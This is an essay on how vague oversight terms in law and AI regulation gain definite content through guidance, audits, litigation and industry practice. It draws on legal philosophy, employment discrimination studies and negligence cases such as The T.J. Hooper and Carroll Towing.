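# How vague oversight terms such as "appropriate" and "meaningful" acquire definite content

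## How vague legal words acquire definite content

Lawmakers who want people to keep control over artificial intelligence (AI) mostly write the duty in general words, such as "meaningful" human involvement in a decision, "appropriate" human judgment over a weapon, "effective" oversight of a risky system or "reasonable" care in building one. These words don't specify how many reviewers a bank or hospital must hire, or what a reviewer must look at. Regulators, standards committees, auditors, judges and the organisations themselves settle those details afterwards, and their answers determine what the duty requires in practice. Courts have been defining "reasonable care" in the same way since the nineteenth century, and accountants have argued for decades over what counts as "adequate" internal controls.

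### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the phrase "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann's example was the statement that there is a cat next door. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the past use of "cat" would not settle whether it was a strange cat or a new species. Waismann thought "gold" had open texture too, even though chemists can identify gold very precisely, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and still emit a new sort of radiation. A less exotic example is "mother", which people applied without trouble until medicine allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry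 the child and a third to raise it.

Philosophers dispute parts of this. Many hold that a word like "gold" picks out a real kind whose boundary science discovers, so there is a right answer about whether an unusual sample is gold. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Little of this matters for legal words, since nobody thinks "appropriate" has a natural boundary to discover.

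The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart carried the idea into law. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are doubtful. Hart called the settled part of a word's meaning its core and the doubtful part its penumbra. Facts do not come already classified, so in the penumbra "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the problem. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and for that reason their aim is unfinished. A council that bans cars has chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers, but it has not chosen between quiet and the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, because nobody thought of them. Whoever decides the toy-car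 case settles the meaning of "vehicle" and also completes the council's aim.

In the English case *Garner v Burr*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses at length, the courts had to decide whether a chicken coop on wheels was a vehicle. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice understood the word "vehicle" equally well but disagreed about whether the law covered Lawrence Burr's coop. The law existed to protect road surfaces, and the appeal court told the magistrates to convict.

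Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that judges rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the park rule would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a statute that forbids sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has dozed off upright while waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but the statute was aimed at people like the man with the blanket. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, grants that the plain words of a law sometimes give a bad answer, but denies that judges must always correct it. A legal system may accept some bad answers to keep every official from rewriting the rules.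 The same dispute arises over oversight terms, since a reviewer's signature on every file may satisfy the words "human review" but defeat their purpose.

Schauer also complains that lawyers use "open texture" as a grand synonym for vagueness. "Vehicle" has a large clear core, but on Schauer's account "reasonable" and "prudent" can be all penumbra. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* is less severe, holding that even a "fair rate" for a public utility has clear failures at the extremes, such as a price that holds the public to ransom. The same seems true of "appropriate oversight". A system that nobody watches and nobody can stop would fail on any reading, though most real arrangements are far from that extreme. Hart's wider sense of "open texture" has stuck in legal writing, where it means that a general word has settled clear cases and leaves new ones for someone to decide. In *On the Open Texture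 of Law*, Schauer (2011) rejects Hart's further claim that open texture leaves every legal rule permanently subject to new exceptions.

Ambiguity is different from vagueness and easier to resolve. An ambiguous word has separate meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and a reader who learns which one the lawmaker meant has no further difficulty. Solum (2010) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness before discussing how to interpret a legal text. The word "tall" is vague in degree, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* notes that there is no absolute answer on whether a man of 180 cm qualifies. A committee can remove this kind of vagueness by picking a number, and Shapiro and Roberts offer 1.835 metres. Waismann argued that open texture can't be removed this way, because nobody knows beforehand where the gaps in a word's definition will appear.

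Legislators leave other words open deliberately. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* describes coalitions whose members vote for the same text with inconsistent intentions, and legislators who hide their intentions or are happy to let the courts decide. These lawmakers could have settled the question when they voted, though the bill might then have failed. An adjective like "meaningful" can be vague in degree, open-textured and a political compromise all at once, so a committee that sets a number to remove the vagueness may unknowingly reopen the political dispute.

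### Rules, standards and who pays for the content

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. Montana for a time told drivers only to go at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, until the state's highest court struck that provision down in 1998. The Montana provision was a legal standard: a duty in general terms, whose content people settle when they apply it. (A technical standard is another thing altogether, a document in which a standards body sets out requirements or methods.)

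Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules and legal standards differ in when someone works out what conduct the law should require. Under a rule, the lawmaker does this before anyone acts. Under a legal standard, the people who must obey do it when they act, and courts do it again when they judge. Which is cheaper depends heavily on how often the question comes up. If the lawmaker's inquiry costs F and each of n organisations would spend c on reaching its own answer, the rule is cheaper when n × c is greater than F, leaving aside court costs and mistakes. For example, if an agency could work out proper oversight of lending systems for $2 million, and 1,000 lenders would otherwise spend $20,000 each, the rule saves $18 million. With only 50 lenders, the legal standard is cheaper, at $1 million.

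Cost is only part of the comparison, because rules can also forbid conduct they should allow and allow conduct they should forbid. Kaplow treated timing and detail as separate questions. Rules and standards can each be long and intricate or a single line, so whether a law is vague or short is a poor guide to which of the two a lawmaker has chosen.

Kaplow's comparison does not emphasize that whoever pays to work out a vague term's content is also the first to decide it. This matters for oversight terms because a bank that has to decide for itself what "appropriate" requires has an interest in an answer it can afford to follow.

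### Four routes to definite content

Operationalizing a general term means turning it into steps, thresholds or records that someone can carry out and check. The four main routes are official guidance and technical standards, audits, litigation, and industry practice. They differ in who is involved and in how much force their results carry.

| Route | Who acts | How far the product binds | What undoes it |
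|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance and technical standards | Agencies; committees of standards bodies | Regulations bind as law. Guidance shows how the agency reads the law, and courts may disagree. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract gives them effect | The agency or committee issues a new version; a court annuls a regulation; the legislature overrides it |
| Audits | Internal and outside auditors | An audit opinion settles nothing about the law, but boards, customers and regulators rely on it | A regulator rejects the method; the profession changes its criteria |
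| Litigation | The parties, then judges | The judgment binds the parties, and later courts where it counts as precedent | An appeal, a higher court or a new statute |
| Industry practice | Firms, software vendors, consultants | It has no force of its own, though courts may treat it as evidence of what is reasonable | A court or regulator condemns it; insurers or customers demand more |

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* gives the classic account of delegation to an agency. The legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and a specialised body then specifies by regulation what those terms require, sometimes after a hearing. The law can withhold penalties until the regulations are made, so companies don't have to guess what the terms mean. Technical standards can carry nearly as much weight as regulations where a law attaches a presumption of conformity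 to them, so that anyone who follows the named standard is treated as compliant unless someone shows otherwise.

Courts give vague terms content after people have acted. Under a duty of due care, people must weigh risk against burden themselves, and may learn only from a judgment that they got the balance wrong. The right precaution also depends on the circumstances. "Stop, look and listen" is sound advice at a railroad crossing, unless looking would not avert the danger. As precedents accumulate, the legal standard comes to resemble a set of rules. Large gaps remain, however, because judges see only the disputes that somebody brings, and Schauer notes that these are a skewed sample of the situations a law governs.

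An auditor has no authority to interpret a statute but must still test whether a company complies with it. The auditor therefore tests a proxy, a checkable substitute for what the term was meant to secure, such as a signature in place of a real review. Once the auditor and the client agree on the proxy, it becomes the term's working meaning inside the company, even if a judge might later reject it. Industry practice is harder to identify because nobody enacts it. Vendors ship software with a default approval screen, consultants carry a template from one client to the next, and after a few years the template becomes standard practice. According to the theory of legal endogeneity, courts and regulators then base their own idea of compliance on those practices, so the industry in effect determines what the law requires of it.

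### In, on and out of the loop

Many arguments over AI oversight concern a person's role in an automated decision. The terms for these roles have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, and people use them loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. A human is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, like someone with a hand on a switch. An engineering scale of automation illustrates the difference. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. If the human does nothing, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

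In ordinary use, a human is "out of the loop" when nobody can step in before the system's action takes effect. Emergency braking in a car is close to this, since it happens too fast for a driver to correct. Baum and Laux point out that people may still control such a system in other ways. Someone may set the brake's sensitivity in advance and revise it later, which they call anticipatory control. Someone else may read the logs each week and adjust the system for the future, but neither person can change a decision already made.

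Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight. An official who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop, but oversees nothing if they click without judging the case. Baum and Laux use "human oversight" only when a person is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. They concede that deciding how much reduction is substantial is a hard problem.

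### One duty, followed down to the audit file

Suppose a statute requires lenders to "ensure appropriate human oversight" of any system that refuses loans. The statute, the bank and the figures below are invented, but a regulated company would usually write its documents in the order shown.

The lawmakers wanted a person to notice and correct the decision when the system refuses someone it should have accepted, and to stop the system when it is failing generally. "Appropriate" makes the amount of oversight depend on what is at stake.

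The bank's compliance department turns this into a policy: a trained credit officer reviews every automated refusal before the bank informs the applicant. The policy is demanding in that it covers every refusal, but it no longer ties review to the stakes, so a family's mortgage gets the same review as a loan for a sofa. It also replaces oversight of the system with review of single cases, so nobody has the job of noticing that refusals in one district have doubled. The policy doesn't cover applicants whom the system accepts on worse terms. The bank could try to narrow the scope further by arguing that the system only supplies a score and the officer makes the decision to refuse. But according to Baum and Laux, the EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

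The operations department then writes a procedure. The officer opens the case, reads the score and the three main reasons the system displays, checks the stated income against a payslip, chooses "uphold" or "override", and enters a code. The officer needs a supervisor's approval to override a refusal but not to uphold it. This procedure leaves out the officer's independent view. The officer sees what the system has selected, cannot telephone the applicant, and has no code for "the model seems to be wrong about people who have just changed jobs". Such a screen encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

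The next step is a control in the bank's software, which holds back each refusal letter until the file contains an officer's name, a time and a code. This makes the officer a true gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no letter leaves without the officer's click. The software checks that the fields are filled but cannot detect whether anybody looked at the payslip, and the filled fields are now the proxy for the review.

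Finally an auditor draws 40 refusals from the month's 6,000, finds all three fields complete in each, and writes "no exceptions". The record does not show how quickly the officers worked. Two officers handle the 6,000 refusals in 20 working days, or 150 a day each, which leaves 2.8 minutes per case in a seven-hour day, including time for the payslip. This may well be nominal review, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome, or does not use them. A bank with ten careful officers would have produced the same audit record. If the board and the regulator accept that record as proof of oversight, this is substitution, in which the documents count in place of the result.

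Nobody in this chain acted in bad faith, and every step made the duty easier to carry out and to check. Some of the loss is recoverable. The bank could log the minutes spent on each case and the share of refusals that officers overturn, though both figures are proxies, and an officer can leave a file open without working on it. The bank could also add deliberately wrong refusals to the queue and count how many the officers catch. This comes closest to measuring what the lawmakers wanted, but it takes the most work because someone has to build the false cases and know the right answer to each.

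## The claim that meanings drift toward what is cheapest to satisfy

The invented bank ended up with 2.8 minutes of review per refusal, and so far only its own auditor had accepted that as oversight. The claim that vague terms drift toward whatever is cheapest to satisfy is about how such a reading could become the standard. On this account, organisations choose the cheapest reading of a term that they can defend, and lawyers, consultants and auditors carry it from client to client until most of an industry follows it. Regulators and courts then take the common practice as evidence of what the term requires. The requirement falls toward the level of the practice, and organisations start looking for a cheaper reading again.

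Almost any change in a vague term's meaning can look like decay to someone who preferred the old reading, so a fair test of the claim has to allow for outcomes that would count against it.

| Outcome | What changes | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening | Less is needed to satisfy the term than before | Regulators or courts accept an arrangement that they once rejected |
| Tightening | More is needed than before | Regulators or courts reject an arrangement that they once accepted |
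| Substitution | Documents or procedures come to count in place of the result | Decision-makers cite a procedure without asking whether it works, and the result does not improve |
| Narrowing of scope | The duty stays the same, but fewer systems or decisions fall under it | Organisations relabel or redesign systems so that the duty no longer applies to them |
| No settled meaning | Nothing becomes definite | Decision-makers keep reaching opposite results on similar facts |

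To tell whether a standard has loosened or tightened, we have to compare how the same arrangement would be judged at different times. In the bank's case, the standard has loosened if two officers handling 6,000 refusals a month would have failed in the law's first year but would pass in its tenth. A standard can also loosen in one respect while tightening in another. A regulator may demand longer and longer records of each review but stop asking whether reviewers ever change a decision, which gives the bank more work and the applicant less protection.

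### What it costs to guess wrong

An organisation's reading of a vague term affects its chance of losing in court or before a regulator, so the least costly reading depends on what losing costs. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what a profit-seeking firm does when it can't tell what a court will require. Their example is a railroad whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. The railroad gains from running more trains and spending less on spark arresters, while the farmers bear the losses from the fires.

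Let x be the risk that the railroad imposes, B(x) its gain and L(x) the farmers' expected loss. The best level for both sides together, x*, is the point at which a little more risk would add exactly as much loss as gain. A railroad that knew the law allowed x* and no more would choose x*. Suppose instead that it knows only the probability F(x) that a court will find its chosen risk too high, and that it must pay for all the fires if the court does. Its expected profit is B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x* the slope of that profit is

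[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*).

The railroad will take too much risk if the slope is positive and too little if it is negative. The term with 1 − F(x*) reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens the incentive to be careful. The term with F′(x*) reflects the reward for extra care, since a slightly safer railroad is less likely to pay anything. Either term can be larger. But if a liable firm pays only for the extra harm caused by its lack of care, the term with F′(x*) disappears and the firm will always take too little care.

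A hypothetical example shows the difference. A lender pays $2 a minute for review, longer review reduces the expected harm to applicants, and the lender thinks a court is equally likely to require 8, 10 or 12 minutes per case.

| Minutes of review | Cost of review | Expected harm to applicants | Both together | Lender's expected bill if it pays for all the harm when liable | Lender's expected bill if it pays only for the extra harm |
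|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $16 | $30 | $46 | $36.00 | $20.33 |
| 10 | $20 | $25 | $45 | $28.33 | $21.00 |
| 12 | $24 | $22 | $46 | $24.00 | $24.00 |

Ten minutes is best overall. The lender chooses 12 under the heavier penalty and 8 under the lighter one, even though the law is equally vague in both cases. Calfee and Craswell also found that a firm that dislikes risk tends further toward too much care. Too little care is most likely when the ideal level of risk is close to zero, because a firm that just misses the ideal then owes little.

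Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. Organisations do look for the least costly defensible reading, almost by definition, but this lowers the requirement only where a wrong guess about the standard has minor consequences or is unlikely to be discovered. A refused borrower seldom learns how long the review took, which suggests that oversight duties often meet that condition.

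### Film licences and insurers

In US copyright law, cautious practice raised the requirement set by a vague term. The law lets people use protected works without permission when the use is "fair", and judges decide what is fair by weighing four factors in each case. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, imagines a documentary maker in Cleveland who films a homeless former factory worker singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. The worker is holding a copy of *Newsweek*, and the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame stands in the background. The film-maker may have a good fair-use defence for the song, the magazine cover and the building, but she will probably buy licences for them anyway, because a court can halt her film before trial and the damages could far exceed the price of a licence.

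The companies she depends on are even more cautious. Distributors expect her to have insurance, and insurers want written releases for every face and distinctive location. One film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it. Book publishers have turned the four factors into word limits ranging from 100 to 1,000, which appear in no statute.

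When a fair-use case does reach court, the judge asks whether the use harms the market for the work, and an established custom of paying for such uses is evidence that the market exists. Buying licences that the law did not require therefore helps to make later licences necessary. In *Rights Accretion Redux*, Gibson (2020) restated the point in its strongest form, arguing that the rights would grow this way even if legislators left the statutes alone for years and no case reached court.

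The film-maker still chose the cheapest course she could defend. Finding out whether she needed permission would usually have cost more than getting it, so the cautious reading was also the cheaper one. Her intermediaries also pushed for caution, because an insurer has to pay when a claim arrives. Consultants and auditors, by contrast, usually answer to the client who hires them. In one experiment, auditors reported more accurately once the firms they audited no longer chose and paid them.

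Gibson finds the effect weaker in trademark law, where judges ask whether consumers would be confused, and muted in patent law, where judges do not use licences to define how far a patent reaches. How readily common practice becomes a requirement therefore depends on what the legal test requires judges to consider. In negligence law, for instance, custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof. In copyright, two studies that Gibson cites documented overcautious licensing among film-makers and other artists, but it is harder to say how much this widened copyright itself, since legislators and judges were also expanding it on purpose.

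### Personnel procedures in discrimination cases

The best evidence that judges take common practice as proof of compliance comes from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes forbid discrimination but do not list the offices or procedures an employer needs. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures, written policies and formal evaluations, which spread until they seemed a normal part of a well-run company. Employment lawyers assured clients that these structures would protect them and then presented the structures to judges. Scholars call such structures symbolic compliance when they show attention to a law without necessarily changing the conduct lawmakers meant to change.

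Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory of legal endogeneity on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of procedures. They did so most often when plaintiffs had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's motive.

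Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to find out who won. The sample consists of roughly every fiftieth qualifying opinion from trial and appeal courts in a legal database, excluding the Supreme Court. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 types of structure. They counted "deference" only if the judge used a structure as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. Even a minimal examination kept a structure out of the count, so the figures probably understate how often judges deferred.

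Some of the opinions they describe gave weight to an employer's policy with little regard for how it worked in practice. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), the appeal court counted it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's harassment policy required the employee to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The court ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do". Other judges did examine how policies were applied. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the court found that the company had often ignored its rule against employing relatives when the applicant was a man, and it ruled for the woman the company had refused to promote.

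Plaintiffs won at least something in 43% of the opinions. After controlling for the type of claim, the court, the plaintiff's characteristics and the year, each structure to which a judge deferred cut the plaintiff's odds to about a third of what they would otherwise have been. That would reduce a 43% chance of winning to about 20%. Plaintiffs did only slightly worse when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved. Deference also became more common. In the trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

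Employers had taken on new work, which judges came to accept in place of evidence of fair treatment, so none of this shows that they had less to do. In 1965 few had a formal grievance procedure, and by 1999 an employer without one lacked an advantage in court that its competitors had. In the table's terms this is substitution, and it counts as loosening only if judged by results alone.

### Other explanations for the same figures

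The procedures may work. If employers with grievance systems discriminate less, they deserve to win more often, and judges can reasonably presume that they discriminate less. Krieger and colleagues did not measure whether the judges' conclusions were correct, so their regressions cannot rule this out. The earlier research they review gives the presumption limited support. Employers that were held accountable for specific hiring and promotion goals did increase the number of women and minority managers, but diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes, which were among the most common measures, did little. In an experiment they cite, white and male participants thought an imaginary company was fairer when its description included diversity structures, even when they read facts showing that women and minorities had fared badly there.

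A judge might also decide for the employer on other grounds and mention the grievance procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions cannot settle this, but their results make some versions of it unlikely. The association holds when they compare opinions by the same judge, and it is strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favour employees. It is just as large in 450 opinions on employers' requests to win without a trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The researchers conclude that many judges do not notice they are drawing an inference. Political bias is therefore a poor explanation, though a judge of any politics may cite the procedure because it is convenient.

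Selection is a more serious problem. Most discrimination complaints end before a judge writes an opinion. If employers with poor procedures learned to settle, the procedures in the remaining cases would be better on average, and deference could rise without any change in how judges think. Krieger and colleagues instead expect selection to hide part of the effect, because lawyers may turn away employees who never used the internal procedure. The data are consistent with both possibilities. The average opinion in the sample dates from 1990, so the low early figures are based on comparatively few cases.

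The word "cheapest" is also questionable. An employer that sets up a grievance office pays salaries it could have avoided by doing nothing. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with laws on financial crime costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. Firms that always found the cheapest reading would be unlikely to spend so much, although the sum does not show how much crime the spending prevents. Both a grievance office and a bank's transaction records give a lawyer something to show a judge or an inspector.

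Calfee and Craswell's formula may explain why organisations would pay for that. Extra care is worth paying for when it lowers the chance of liability, and care that no enforcer can see does not. The invented bank has a strong reason to record a name, a time and a code in every file, and almost no reason to give its officers more minutes. Practice should therefore drift toward whatever is easiest to document, which is sometimes cheap and sometimes expensive. This version of the claim fits the employment cases better than the original.

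### A small model of the feedback

How far practice could move a requirement depends mainly on the gap between them. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A regulator begins by expecting 10 minutes of human review per case. In each cycle, which might be a round of inspections or a new edition of the guidance, the expectation moves a quarter of the way toward average practice. If S is the expectation and practice stands at a share k of it, then

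next S = S + 0.25 × (kS − S).

With practice at 60% of the expectation, S falls 10% per cycle, to 9 minutes after one cycle and about 4.8 after seven, when the average reviewer spends 2.9 minutes on a case. With practice at 110%, S rises 2.5% per cycle and reaches about 11.9 minutes after seven. The regulator behaves identically in both runs, so whether S falls or rises depends entirely on whether organisations do less or more than the regulator expects. If some organisations in an industry are at 60% and the rest at 110%, the expectation holds steady only when four out of five are at 110%.

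A regulator can limit the fall by using evidence other than current practice. Suppose that in each cycle it also moves the expectation a tenth of the way back toward the original 10 minutes, because it has read complaints or tested reviewers on cases with known answers. If practice stays at 60% of the expectation, the expectation is about 6 minutes after seven cycles and never drops below 5.

Practice would probably not stay at a fixed share either. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm's behaviour follows a change in the standard but generally changes by less. Starting from 6 minutes, if each minute off the expectation took only half a minute off practice, the two would converge at 2 minutes and stop falling. The model counts only minutes, so it leaves out substitution, such as an officer meeting a ten-minute expectation by keeping a file open while answering email.

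### Compliance documents that cost almost nothing

A written reason in a loan file used to be fair evidence that somebody had read the file, because writing the reason took about as long as reading the file. AI makes it weaker evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will take over many compliance tasks, including tracking changes in the law, turning legal requirements into internal procedures, filing transparency reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators. Some of the compliance burden would remain, because AI cannot shorten a waiting period set by law or supply input that has to come from a human.

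Human oversight falls largely under that last exception. A bank can use software to draft, at almost no cost, a fluent and specific reason for every refusal its officers uphold, but ten minutes of an officer's time costs as much as before. Real review therefore becomes more expensive relative to documentation, which makes it more tempting to count the documents as oversight instead.

O'Keefe and Frazier draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same fall in costs. They propose "automatability triggers", clauses under which a regulation takes effect only once software can do the compliance work cheaply. Under their sample clause, the law would take effect only once a tool could determine whether an AI model is covered, for at most $10,000 per model and with error rates of 1% or less. Legislators would thus make low cost an explicit condition of the requirement in advance. The proposal addresses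 the risk of regulating too early, but they acknowledge that it could delay rules until after the danger has arrived.

They also suggest that a company which properly runs an approved compliance tool might face fewer inspections, or receive a presumption of compliance that a regulator could rebut. A statute might even treat use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care. Companies that fed the tool misleading information would lose the protection. This improves on the discrimination cases, because a regulator would examine the tool before anyone relied on it. After approval, however, compliance would be inferred from use of the tool, much as judges inferred it from grievance procedures, and a conclusive rule would prevent an injured person from showing that the tool had missed something.

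*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes how such a tool might work. A program called the Inspector checks an AI system against the regulations. If it finds a fault, a program called the Mechanic alters the system's code, data, models or documentation, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds none. Marino and Lane regard a false finding of compliance as the most serious error, and they trace it partly to facts that never reach the Inspector. When the Inspector checks human oversight, the missing facts are likely to be about the reviewer, such as whether the officer looked at the payslip. The Mechanic could then end the cycle by improving the description of the review without changing the review itself.

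AI also makes testing easier, because a system that drafts reasons for upholding real refusals can just as easily draft deliberately wrong refusals for the officers' queue. If an auditor added 50 of these to the month's 6,000 and the officers could not tell them from real ones, the auditor could estimate what share of wrong decisions the officers catch.

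## "Reasonable care" in negligence, data security and AI law

Judges in American discrimination cases gradually came to accept an employer's usual procedures as proof of fair treatment. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and defendants had long offered a similar kind of proof by arguing that everyone else in their trade did the same thing. Courts have answered that argument differently for tugboats, doctors and companies that hold personal data.

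### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. Two hours earlier, the government weather station at Arlington had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds. Both masters owned radio receivers, but neither set was working. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost its last barge off New Jersey.

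The tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) could point out that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, replied that a trade's customs are persuasive but that a trade "never may set its own tests". Some precautions, he wrote, are so important "that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A reliable radio cost little, and a tug at sea had no other way to get the forecast. Hand also had unusually good evidence of what careful masters did with a forecast, because four other tows had put in at the breakwater after a milder report that morning.

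The decision is narrower than its best-known sentences suggest. Hand found no custom of going without radios, since some tugs carried them and some did not, so the court never had to condemn a universal practice. The barge owner also lost. It said it had used due diligence to keep the barges seaworthy, but the pumps on both barges had failed. The court called the earlier pump inspections "perfunctory" and did not count them as due diligence, because they could not have found the fault.

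### The Carroll Towing formula

Judge Learned Hand set out what reasonable care depends on in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York harbour when the barge *Anna C* broke loose. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the man hired to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier without a good excuse.

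Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule. He proposed that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P × L.

Suppose, in an invented example, that keeping a bargee aboard costs $30 per working day and a sinking costs $100,000. If an unattended barge in a crowded harbour has a 1 in 2,000 chance per day of breaking loose and sinking, the expected loss is $50 a day, so leaving it unattended is careless. In a quiet harbour where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10, so the owner may leave it unattended. Strictly, P should be the reduction in risk that the precaution brings. If a bargee could save the barge four times out of five, his presence in the crowded harbour is worth $40 a day, which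 still exceeds $30. If he could save it only half the time, his presence is worth $25, and the owner need not pay for him.

The court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours in a busy wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and said that custom might control that question.

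The formula identifies the relevant facts but does not supply them, which is a problem for duties of oversight. A bank knows what its officers' time costs, so it has a good figure for B. It has much weaker figures for how often it wrongly refuses a loan and how much the applicant loses as a result. It also has little reason to improve them, because better figures might show that it should spend more on oversight.

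### Doctors who set their own standard

For much of the twentieth century, courts let doctors set their own legal standard of care, which Hand said no trade could do. A doctor who followed the customary practice of other doctors was not negligent. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, writes that courts around 1900 held doctors to the same rule as everyone else, and that doctors gained this power as their social status grew. Judges doubted that lay jurors could assess medical practice, and they trusted doctors to put patients ahead of income. As late as 2017, Wisconsin's highest court affirmed a decision under which customary care did not have to be "scientifically tested or proven effective".

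The drift claim applies most directly here, because the practice was itself the requirement. Peters reports that oncologists were so confident in radical mastectomy that they prevented clinical trials of it for decades, and the operation turned out to be worthless. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors also overused hysterectomies, heart bypasses and caesarean sections, and physicians who owned a laboratory ordered more laboratory tests. Practice moved toward what was profitable, which sometimes meant too little care and sometimes too much.

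The best-known case rejecting medical custom is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington. Barbara Helling had consulted two eye doctors for years about her contact lenses. By the time one of them measured her eye pressure, she was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision to glaucoma. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The jury found for the doctors, but the court quoted *Hooper* and reversed, holding as a matter of law that reasonable care required the test.

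The court called the test simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, but it did not work out whether the benefit justified the cost. Suppose each test cost $10 and 500 of every 25,000 young patients needed a $100 follow-up after a false alarm. Finding one case would cost $300,000, which most people would probably pay to save a young person's sight. If each patient needed three rounds of testing before 40, the cost would be $900,000, and the choice would be less obvious. The court instead reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to accuse the doctors of carelessness when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. In his view, the court was really imposing liability without fault.

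Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that required patients to show that a doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. Legislators had apparently meant to restore the old rule, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the state's highest court noted that they had changed "practiced" in the bill to "possessed". Doctors may possess the skill to do a test that they usually skip, so the court held that *Helling* survived.

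Few courts elsewhere followed *Helling* in declaring a whole profession negligent, but many moved away from custom more quietly. Peters counted 12 jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more that asked what a reasonable physician would have done, together about 40% of the total. A later memorandum, prepared for the American Law Institute, found that pattern jury instructions in most states now use similar language. Even where custom remained the official test, trial judges often let experts say whether care was "acceptable" without asking how common it was, which in many cases the experts could not have known.

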